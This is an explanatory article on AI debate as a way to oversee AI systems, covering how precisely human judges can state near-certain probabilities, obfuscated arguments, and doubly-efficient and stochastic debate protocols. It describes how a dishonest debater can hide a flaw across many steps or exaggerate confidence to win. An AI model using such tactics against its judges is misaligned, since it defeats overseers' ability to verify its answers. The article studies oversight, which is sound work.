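# Designing AI debate protocols that tolerate coarse human probability judgments

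## What AI debate is and where it needs probabilities

AI debate is a proposed way to train and check AI systems on questions that are too complex for a person to answer or verify unaided. Two AI systems, typically copies of the same model, argue about a claim, and a human judge settles a small part of the dispute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict serves as the training signal. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

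A debate can narrow a broad question to one that is easy to check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine one AI system that writes a large software change and a second that reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that an outside library called there behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs another version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the change.

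That exchange follows one path down a tree of claims, called the decomposition. In a simplified version, the author supports the claim "this change works" with ten subclaims, one for each function, and supports each of those with ten more, one for each step inside the function. This tree has a width q of 10 (subclaims per claim) and a depth d of 2 (levels of subclaims). It ends in q^d = 100 leaf questions, each small enough for the judge to answer directly, and the debate reaches only one of them.

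The debaters also need an aggregation rule, agreed at the start, that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. For the code change, the natural rule is that every subclaim must be true, since one bug can break the whole change. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a looser rule, which accepts a statistical assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. The theory models the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a single question and returns yes or no.

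One leaf can provide evidence about the other 99 because the opponent selects it while looking for a flaw. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that one debater has the whole tree in mind and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent, rewarded for finding a flawed leaf, leads the judge to a sound one, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. This inference assumes that the opponent searched well, so a transcript is weak evidence on its own.

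Designers of debate rules try to prove two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true answer wins, or earns at least a stated reward, so working code is accepted. Soundness means that a debater defending a false answer loses, or earns less than an honest one would, so debaters have no incentive to pass off broken code as working.

### A hundred steps that must all hold

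A debate needs probabilities when the evidence for a subclaim is uncertain or the debaters themselves are unsure, but not when someone can simply look up the answer, such as a version number. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater wins by refuting a single one of the opponent's points, which lets a debate follow one path and ignore the rest of the tree. They saw that this causes trouble for some good arguments, which combine several pieces of weak evidence, because an opponent could refute any one of them. They suggested that debaters state a confidence for each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if its defender has overstated it. They added that this would need experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

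This is hard because a small difference in the probability that each step is right can make a large difference to the probability that the whole code change works. Suppose that the change works only if all 100 steps are right, and that errors in different steps are independent. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the change is probably broken. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance is 0.999^100, or 90%, so the change probably works.

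| Probability that each step is right | Probability that all 100 are right |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 22% |
| 99.0% | 37% |
| 99.3% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A judge who rounds to whole percentages cannot decide the case, and few people can reliably estimate a probability to the next digit. An answer of 99% covers everything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the probability of the conclusion could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. An answer of 100% puts it between 61% and certainty. A careful judge might be reluctant to call anything certain, and would then answer 99% for both the good change and the bad one.

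Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the probability that 100 steps all hold when each is 99% likely could be anywhere from 0, if the errors never overlap, to 99%, if they always occur together. At 99.9% per step, the conclusion is at least 90% likely however the errors are related. So the extra digit matters even more when nobody knows how the steps depend on one another.

Probabilities also change how a debate has to be scored. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a claim that is 98% likely to be true, to which the honest debater assigns 98% and the dishonest one 99.99%. The overconfident answer looks better whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98 times in 100, so debaters who train to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate. The proposed remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by reporting its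 real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the 98% answer averages −0.098 and the 99.99% answer −0.184, because the rule heavily penalizes the 99.99% answer when the claim is false. This fixes the debaters' incentives, but at a leaf question the judge still has to decide which probability was nearer the truth.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues proved that with ideal play, debate before a judge with limited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding perfect play in many board games. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but real debaters have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

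*Writeup*, an early 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, uses a toy case to show how debate is meant to work. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support the claim, it has to say how many are in each half of the range. The honest debater challenges the false count, which is five primes up to 10 when there are four. After that range is split again, the dishonest debater is left claiming that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the judge can see that 7 is the only one.

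The honest debater can lose, however, when the range is too long for either debater to count and both have only rough estimates. A debater who has overstated the total by eight can hide the surplus by dividing it evenly at each split, with four in each half, then two, then one. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so it has to choose one at random. After six splits, the expected error in the remaining range is one eighth of a unit. By then the range may be short enough to count, and the count will most likely match the dishonest debater's claim.

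In the starkest version of this problem, a dishonest debater claims that a large number N is prime when it is composite, meaning that it has factors between 1 and N. Quick tests can show that N is composite without revealing its factors, and if N is suitably chosen, nobody knows a feasible way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and N into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. Both debaters can run the test and learn that at least one of these q claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor N to know which. It guesses an interval, the dishonest debater divides that interval again, and after enough rounds they almost certainly reach a single number that does not divide N. The judge confirms that it does not, and the dishonest debater wins.

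This is an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, though both may know that one exists. Barnes and Christiano used a 2,048-bit number from cryptography as their example. They did not think it would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof behind a primality test is far easier than finding factors. They worried that other obfuscated arguments look just like honest ones. An honest argument can also have many steps that must all hold, and a dishonest opponent can object that there is a mistake somewhere that it cannot find. Any step the judge checks will always be right in the honest argument, and almost always right in the obfuscated one. To tell the two apart by checking single steps, the judge must make the same fine distinction that the decision about the code change depended on.

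They also showed how to build such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody can say which. The debater can split each of them again the same way, using a new fifty-fifty statement every time, and exactly one of the resulting claims will still be false. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true, supporting a conclusion that is certainly false. A judge who treated the claims as independent and multiplied their probabilities would give that conclusion a 37% chance of being true.

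### What happened in debates between people

The concern came from experiments at OpenAI, where Barnes and colleagues had people play the part of the AI systems. Debaters who understood physics argued before judges who did not, using short, deceptive questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They changed the rules in response to several early failures, such as dishonest debaters dodging questions or shifting the meaning of a word. Arguments too big for either debater to see through were harder to prevent with rules. In one debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides and was fairly sure from an energy argument that the dishonest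 case was wrong, but could not find the faulty step.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. For comparison, they wrote out parts of two honest argument trees. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and the debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

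Honest debaters attacking a false argument also gave probabilities that barely differed from their opponents'. Someone who knows that an argument is wrong, but not where, can only spread the doubt over all its steps. If exactly one of 100 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, an honest debater gives each step a 99% chance of being true, while the opponent says 100%. A reader of the post noticed this pattern in a debate about a ball on a string, where the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as a person would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

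Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had constructed a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably get good at making them. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes conceded that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues read the same work more strongly, as a sign that debates in some settings are likely to drift into obfuscation. Barnes's reading seems safer, because the debates make the problem credible but do not establish how often it would arise between trained AI systems.

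One response is to ask the judge for the number. Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges give probabilities so they could express low confidence when a debate was not helping them. They argued that debate should stay useful if judges can at least avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater can exploit. That may be reasonable to ask about one final answer, but it is much less reasonable for each of 100 steps, where an error of under one percentage point per step reverses the result. Li and colleagues would rather distrust any argument this fragile that relies on fuzzy human judgment, and recent protocols cap the fragility with a number, ρ. The remaining questions are which numbers a debate needs to reach the right verdict and whether they must come from the human judge.

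## How precisely people can state probabilities near zero and one

A judge who uses probabilities to decide on the code change has to distinguish a step that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 99.9% likely. Random noise, rounding or systematic bias in people's answers can hide that difference, and each calls for a different remedy.

Random noise might lead the same person to answer 99% today and 99.9% tomorrow, and averaging many independent answers reduces it. Rounding makes people give the same answer, such as 100%, for two steps with different probabilities. Averaging identical answers does not recover the difference, so the judge needs a finer scale or a different kind of question. Systematic bias pushes most answers in the same direction, and averaging them only gives a more stable wrong number. Correcting it requires comparing past answers with the truth, then training the judge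 or adjusting the answers.

Noise does less damage when a judge rates every step of an argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and the judge's errors are independent and typically multiply or divide the odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by about 2.7. The errors largely cancel, and the product of the 100 answers is usually near 85%, compared with a true figure of 90%. In a debate, however, the judge rates only one step, so nothing cancels. The judge could easily answer 99.7% for that step, and 100 steps at 99.7% have only a 74% chance of all being right.

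### How often near-certain answers are wrong

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the early experiments on whether people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. In a typical experiment, people decide whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur and say how likely their answer is to be correct. The experimenters then group answers with similar probabilities and count how many in each group were right. People were overconfident in most tasks, and acted as though they could draw much finer distinctions than they could.

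People made large errors when they stated probabilities near certainty. In some experiments, they gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, with a 1% chance that the quantity lay above the range and a 1% chance that it lay below. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. If the misses were split evenly between the two ends, each limit that people were 99% sure of was wrong 10% to 25% of the time.

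Weather forecasters did much better. They had usually spent years attaching probabilities to their forecasts, and they learned soon after each forecast whether it had rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this encouraging, but they could not say how much training or what kind of feedback other people would need.

These experiments were not designed to separate 99% from 99.9%. Many of their groups covered ten percentage points, which put 90% and 99.9% together. Even with finer groups, the test would need many questions, because a judge would have to give about 3,000 correct answers in a row before an observer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. Testing AI forecasters also takes many questions, so Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built a system to write and resolve them automatically (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026).

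Good calibration would not be enough either. Suppose half the steps a judge sees are 99% likely to be right and half are 99.9% likely. A judge who answers 99.45% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the two kinds apart. Forecasting researchers call the ability to make such distinctions "resolution" and score it separately from calibration.

### A model of systematic bias

Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney reviewed distorted probability judgments from many kinds of task in 2012, and described them with a straight line on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about 6.9 at 99.9%. Their model is:

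stated log-odds = γ × true log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of the crossover point

The crossover point is the probability that people state correctly. When γ is below 1, people's answers are too close to that point, so they overestimate probabilities below it and underestimate those above it. When γ is above 1, their answers are too far from it.

With an illustrative γ of 0.7 and a crossover at 50%, the log-odds at the crossover are 0, so the second term disappears. A true probability of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.907. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 4.835, or odds of about 126 to 1, which is a probability of 99.2%. If the judge rates all 100 steps this way, the product of the answers is 45%, so a change that probably works looks more likely to fail than to work.

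The opposite bias is more dangerous for soundness. With a γ of 1.5, a judge states 99.9% for a step that is 99% likely to be right, and a change that is probably broken appears to have a 90% chance of working.

| True probability of each step | True probability of all 100 | Stated at γ = 0.7 | Product of 100 such answers | Stated at γ = 1.5 | Product of 100 such answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
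| 99% | 37% | 96.1% | 2% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.2% | 45% | 99.997% | 99.7% |

People differ in the direction of their bias. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a sequence of displays and estimated a relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse (γ above 1). The overconfidence in the quiz experiments also looks more like this reverse pattern, although noise could explain part of it, since some answers are extreme only by chance.

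If γ is known, dividing the stated log-odds by γ corrects the bias. A γ of 0.7 also makes rounding less harmful, because the judge's answers for the two kinds of step round to 96% and 99%. But correcting with the wrong γ can introduce a large error. Suppose an unbiased judge correctly states 99%, and someone corrects the answer as if γ were 0.7. The corrected figure is 99.86%, which raises the apparent chance that the whole change works from 37% to 87%.

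A γ measured on one task may not hold for another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state better-calibrated probabilities. The training worked, but its benefit carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

Asking for less detail does not alone remove the bias. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tried a procedure that put less emphasis on numbers and made people compare how much they knew about different questions. Apart from small improvements in a few areas, the participants did no better than people in earlier experiments. A judge who is too sure that a step is 99.9% likely to be right will probably also be too quick to call it "almost certain".

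Some evidence suggests that people are more sensitive to differences in probability near certainty than elsewhere. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, notes that people find it easier to tell the stated proportions 0.99 and 1 apart than 0.50 and 0.51. This fits the log-odds scale, on which the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. But those people were comparing stated numbers, whereas a debate judge has to produce a number from evidence.

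The mental scale may also have a limited range, as Zhang's group proposes in a later paper, *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*. If a judge's scale stopped at log-odds of 5, for example, all probabilities above 99.3% would seem the same, and no correction to the judge's answers could separate them.

### How much detail forecasters' numbers carry

People round probabilities heavily even when nobody asks them to. *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19* reports that people in a household survey tended to answer in multiples of 5 and 10, a pattern the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari had found earlier. Some surveys allow only rounded answers. For *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, interviewers in India asked people to show how likely they were to reach a given age by placing up to ten beans on a plate. The designers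 accepted answers in steps of 10 percentage points to make the task easier.

If a judge rounds to the nearest 5 points, an answer of 100% covers everything from 97.5% upward. For the code change, the chance that a hundred steps rated 100% are all right could then be anywhere from 8% to 100%. Debate experiments also use fairly coarse scales. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs AI judges to give a confidence from 0 to 100, so a judge that answers in whole numbers can't report anything between 99 and 100.

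The best evidence that people can state probabilities more precisely comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5 percentage points.

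Friedman and colleagues tested whether the remaining detail was useful by dividing the scale into equal bins, replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measuring how much the Brier score rose. This score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so a higher score is worse. If the detail had been meaningless, removing it would not have raised the score.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
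|---|---|---|
| Seven bins | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Rounding increased their error by a large percentage partly because their errors were small, but their finer distinctions clearly carried information. On average, Friedman and colleagues could sort a superforecaster's answers into about 11 bins before more detail stopped making a measurable difference to accuracy. For other forecasters of average skill, the number was between three and four.

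Rounding also affected the two groups differently near certainty. The top bin ran from 86% to 100%, so rounding turned every forecast in it into about 93%. This raised superforecasters' average error on those forecasts by 86%. For forecasters as a whole, average error rose by 3.4%, but rounding slightly improved the score on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. So for many people, the extra detail in an extreme forecast mostly reflected overconfidence.

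This is good evidence that a superforecaster's 98% means something different from 93%, but weak evidence about whether 99% means something different from 99.9%. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change every forecast of 100% to 99%, because a single wrong forecast of 100% would have carried an infinite penalty. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. The example was the difference between 5% and 2%, which is more than three times the gap that decides the code change.

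Designers of a debate protocol could therefore reasonably expect ordinary judges to distinguish three or four broad levels of likelihood, and judges with a strong record to distinguish steps of about 10 percentage points. Training might increase this precision a little, since forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of probability training could use more bins than others. So could forecasters assigned to teams. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill.

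### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on risks to humanity's survival, has tried to find better ways of asking about very unlikely events. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, it says this is difficult because people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. A debate could easily cause such overestimates, because the opponent's job is to draw the judge's attention to one possible flaw.

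The form of the question also strongly affects the answers. In a survey of the public, the institute asked for the odds of human extinction by 2100 and gave examples for comparison, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. Similar questions that asked for percentages had produced answers of a few percent, over 100,000 times higher. Superforecasters and experts may be less easily swayed. Still, a finer scale may not solve the rounding problem, because it can introduce a bias much larger than the rounding error it removes.

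It will be hard to learn which format works best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the tournament's early results, reports that most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were very low. Those questions are still open. Even after they close, the fact that a few disasters did not happen will be little evidence of whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast.

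Records of similar cases can give the judge a more precise probability than intuition can. Suppose a company has checked 10,000 routine steps like the disputed one and found 10 faults. The judge can then start from a 99.9% chance that the step is right, without having to sense the difference between 99% and 99.9%. Because the company found so few faults, the true rate is still uncertain, and the chance that 100 such steps are all right could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. That is precise enough to accept the change. The judge still has to decide whether the disputed step resembles the recorded ones, and a dishonest debater would have good reason to argue about that.

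An explicit statistical model can estimate the frequency of events that have not yet appeared in the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests two ways of predicting how often an AI system will produce rare outputs, using samples too small to contain a clear case. The method based on extreme value statistics had an average error of about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. The other method assumed a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale, and had an error of 3.3 to 4.0. A statistical model can therefore give useful estimates for very rare events, but only if it is well chosen.

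### From quiz questions to steps in an argument

All these results come from questions about facts, events or frequencies. No published study seems to have measured how accurately people state near-certain probabilities for the subclaims of an argument. The closest debate experiments ask about the whole claim. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges stated their confidence before and after hearing either two AI systems debate or a single AI adviser. Debate improved their average Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335 and left judges clearly overconfident when they stated high confidence. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

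Some subclaims may be easier to judge than world events because they do not require forecasting. Friedman and colleagues expected people to find it easier to assess the present and past than to predict the future, but their data could not test this.

Judging a debate is also harder than forecasting the weather because a judge may never find out whether an unusual subclaim was true, whereas forecasters get frequent feedback on similar cases. Debaters influence which steps the judge sees, so a judge might be right about 98 steps out of 100 and still fail because a dishonest debater can look for one of the other two. Calibration studies measure average performance on questions that were not chosen to exploit a particular judge's mistakes. To find out how far a protocol can rely on its judges, experimenters would need thousands of subclaims with known answers, such as steps in programs with planted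 bugs, and debaters who choose which of them the judge sees.

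## Yes-or-no checks of a single step, and counting many answers

A judge who cannot tell 99% from 99.9% may still be able to say whether a single step is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate that the judge can settle with one such yes-or-no answer. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge needs far less.

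For the code change, debater A writes out the whole argument that the change works, step by step. Debater B names a step it says is wrong and the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only those steps and decides whether the disputed step follows from the earlier ones. A wins if it does, and B wins otherwise.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the honest debater always wins. If the change works, A can write an argument with only correct steps, so B has nothing to attack. If the change is broken, A's argument must contain a wrong step, because correct steps cannot lead to a wrong conclusion. B can find that step by working through the argument, since the theory assumes that both debaters can predict the judge's answer to any question. The judge answers only one question, however many steps the argument has.

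Checking one step also keeps the judge's errors from accumulating. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of steps and makes mistakes at random. A judge who checked all 100 steps of a correct argument would have a 63% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one, while a judge who checked a single step would be wrong 1% of the time. This advantage disappears if a debater can steer the dispute to a step the judge gets wrong.

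In the theory, the judge's answers also define what counts as a correct step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that the debate reaches the verdict the judge would have reached by checking every step, even if that verdict is wrong.

They also give a version in which A describes only the state of the computation at the halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and A and B repeat this on that half. A million steps take about 20 rounds, but the judge has to check a full description of the computation's state from each round, and those descriptions can be long. Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020, avoids this by allowing the judge to read only the disputed lines. It lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. With a language model, this only requires running the model again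 without the earlier messages.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read to settle a debate. They call the minimum the problem's debate query complexity. For their main bound, they describe a problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

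In a debate about a circuit, A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log2(size) bits to identify that gate, where size is the number of gates in the circuit, and three more bits for A's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is log2(size) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2^20).

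Without cross-examination, the debaters can walk down the circuit from its output, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The judge then reads one bit for each layer of gates, plus one at the end. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits.

The most general result is that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. Here n is the length of the input, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of its logarithm, so doubling the input's length raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of n. The "/poly" means the computer also gets extra information, called advice, which depends only on the input's length and whose size also grows no faster than some power of n.

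Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that O(log n) bits are enough by starting with an ordinary debate, whose judge may have to read a lot. A then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and B points to one step as wrong. The judge needs to check only that step.

According to the paper, a problem with a million-bit input needs at least about 20 queries if every input bit matters. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit needed for the judge's original calculation. It is 43 queries for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³ gates, where n is the input length, and both numbers are small for problems this difficult.

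The number of bits read doesn't measure how accurately a person judges. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, and the other three are used in a mechanical check that the judge is assumed to perform perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions a debate would need if some of them called for human judgment, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which excludes the problem of obfuscated arguments.

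### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about questions of judgment, so doubly-efficient debate also has a version for a judge whose answers vary. In the 2024 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest thinking of this judge as a person picked at random from a population. If three quarters of the population would say yes to a question, the judge says yes with probability 3/4. Nobody has to state that number, because a poll can estimate it from yes-or-no answers.

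Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

1. Find the existing studies.
2. Exclude those with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Run a specified statistical analysis on the rest.
4. Measure how and why the studies' results differ.

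Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, and a large review might raise that question thousands of times. A claims that the plan, carried out with real people's answers, would say yes at least two thirds of the time. B disputes this. For each step, the debate then runs as follows:

1. A states what share of people would say yes. For one study, A says that 3/4 of raters would see a clear flaw.
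2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is no higher than A's share, the answer to this step is yes. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and A excludes it.
4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it, claiming that A's share is wrong.
5. If B stops the debate, the judge polls people on that one question. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and loses otherwise.
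6. If B never stops the debate, the answer to the last step is the verdict.

The joint random number prevents A from stating an accurate probability of 3/4 and then always choosing the outcome that helps its case. The result is random if either debater's number is truly random. A debate that runs to the end is therefore one simulated run of the plan, with A's predictions in place of real answers.

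The researcher can let A propose the plan and justify each part. The debate then begins by checking whether each part is clearly correct, which is another yes-or-no question the judge can poll people on.

Because the outcome is partly random, the honest debater can lose by bad luck. The theorem covers problems for which the plan's answer is yes more than 2/3 of the time if the right answer is yes, and less than 1/3 of the time if it is no. A then wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true and at most 2/5 when it is false. Irving (2023) explained in an online discussion of the result, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, that the honest side's chance only needs to be above one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then raises the accuracy. If each debate is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates is right 99%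 of the time.

### How much a plan can magnify small errors

No poll can catch an arbitrarily small error in A's predictions, and a long plan can turn many small errors into a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to plans that are K-Lipschitz, which means that they magnify errors by less than a factor K. Take the real population and any other population that would answer the same questions. The plan is K-Lipschitz if:

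|P(plan says yes, real population) − P(plan says yes, other population)| < K × the largest difference between the two populations in the share saying yes to any one question

If K is 2 and every share is within one percentage point of the truth, the probability that the plan outputs yes shifts by less than two percentage points. In more recent protocols, a related number, ρ, limits how much errors in subclaims can grow.

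K depends heavily on how the plan combines the answers. These are approximate values for plans that use about 100 answers:

| Rule for combining the answers | How people answer each question | K |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer at random | Any | 1 |
| Go with the majority | 90% say yes | 2 |
| Say yes only if every answer is yes | 99.9% say yes | 95 |
| Say yes if the number of yes answers is odd | Nearly everyone agrees | 100 |

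The 2024 version uses the last rule, which computer scientists call XOR, as an example of a calculation not worth attempting. If each of 100 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, the result is wrong 43% of the time.

The theorem also bounds the computation and human input the debate needs. For a K-Lipschitz plan with T steps and questions of length l, the honest debaters' computing time grows at most in proportion to K²T log T, and the judge's in proportion to K² + l log T. The number of human answers grows in proportion to K². Carrying out the plan with real people instead takes at most T answers, so the debate saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

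The code change fails this test. It has 100 steps that must all be right, so K is about 95, while √T is 10. K² is about 9,000, so the judge would do better to ask about all 100 steps. The theorem doesn't reduce the judge's work for the kind of argument where fine probabilities matter.

A different plan could make K much smaller by asking nine people about every step and taking the majority answer, so that a few stray mistakes no longer change the outcome. If 99.9% of people would say yes to each step, K falls to about 4. The number of answers, T, rises to 900, so K is well below √T, which is 30.

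But majority voting removes disagreement among people, not uncertainty in the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a step 99% likely to be right, and everyone who checks it says yes. The share saying yes is 100%, which leaves out the remaining 1% of doubt. If a change depends on 100 such steps, it has a 37% chance of working, but the votes make it look certain. A poll measures how many people accept a step, which can differ greatly from how likely the step is to be right. A plan that needs this probability has to get it from another source, such as records of how often similar steps failed.

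### How many answers a poll needs

A count of many people's yes-or-no answers can be much more precise than any one person's judgment. For example, about 1,200 independent answers are enough to tell whether 99% or 99.9% of people would say yes. About 12 of the answers will be no if the figure is 99%, and about one if it is 99.9%. If we conclude 99.9% when there are fewer than five noes and 99% otherwise, we will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

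Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is large enough whatever the true share is. In a poll of n independent answers, the share of yes answers has at most a 2e^(−2ns²) chance of being off from the true share by s or more. About 1,060 answers, from ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), are therefore enough for an error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. If 3/4 of people would see a flaw in the caffeine study, such a poll would almost always get between 742 and 848 yes answers.

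The theorem needs far greater accuracy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a precision parameter D to 150K, rounded up. A loses if the poll result differs from A's prediction by 1/(4D) or more. The poll needs 192 × D² × ln(100) answers. With K = 1, D is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so the poll needs about 20 million answers (192 × 22,500 × 4.605). For the original code change, with K at about 95, it would need about 180 billion.

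Much of the 20 million-answer requirement comes from choices that made the proof convenient. Hoeffding's inequality would require only a sixth as many answers as the inequality in the proof, or about 3.3 million. The choice of D is also cautious, keeping the total effect of A's errors on the outcome below 1/150. With D = 15K, the poll shrinks further, to about 33,000 answers, and the same proof still puts A's chance of winning above one half if A is honest (at least 57%) and below one half if A is dishonest (at most 46%).

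| Poll | Largest error, in percentage points | Confidence | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poll, Hoeffding | 5 | 99% | 1,060 |
| K = 1, D = 15, Hoeffding | 0.83 | 98% | 33,000 |
| K = 1, D = 150, Hoeffding | 0.083 | 98% | 3.3 million |
| K = 1, D = 150, original formula | 0.083 | 98% | 20 million |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers to trust those when in doubt. The figure of 20 million is therefore better seen as a product of how one proof was written than as a requirement of debate. In the code Irving posted, the random draw is a fixed part of the rules, so the debaters do not have to supply the numbers. The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains that the Lean proof covers the protocol's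 correctness and measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. The computer check rules out logical errors, but it cannot show that real people answer as the oracle does.

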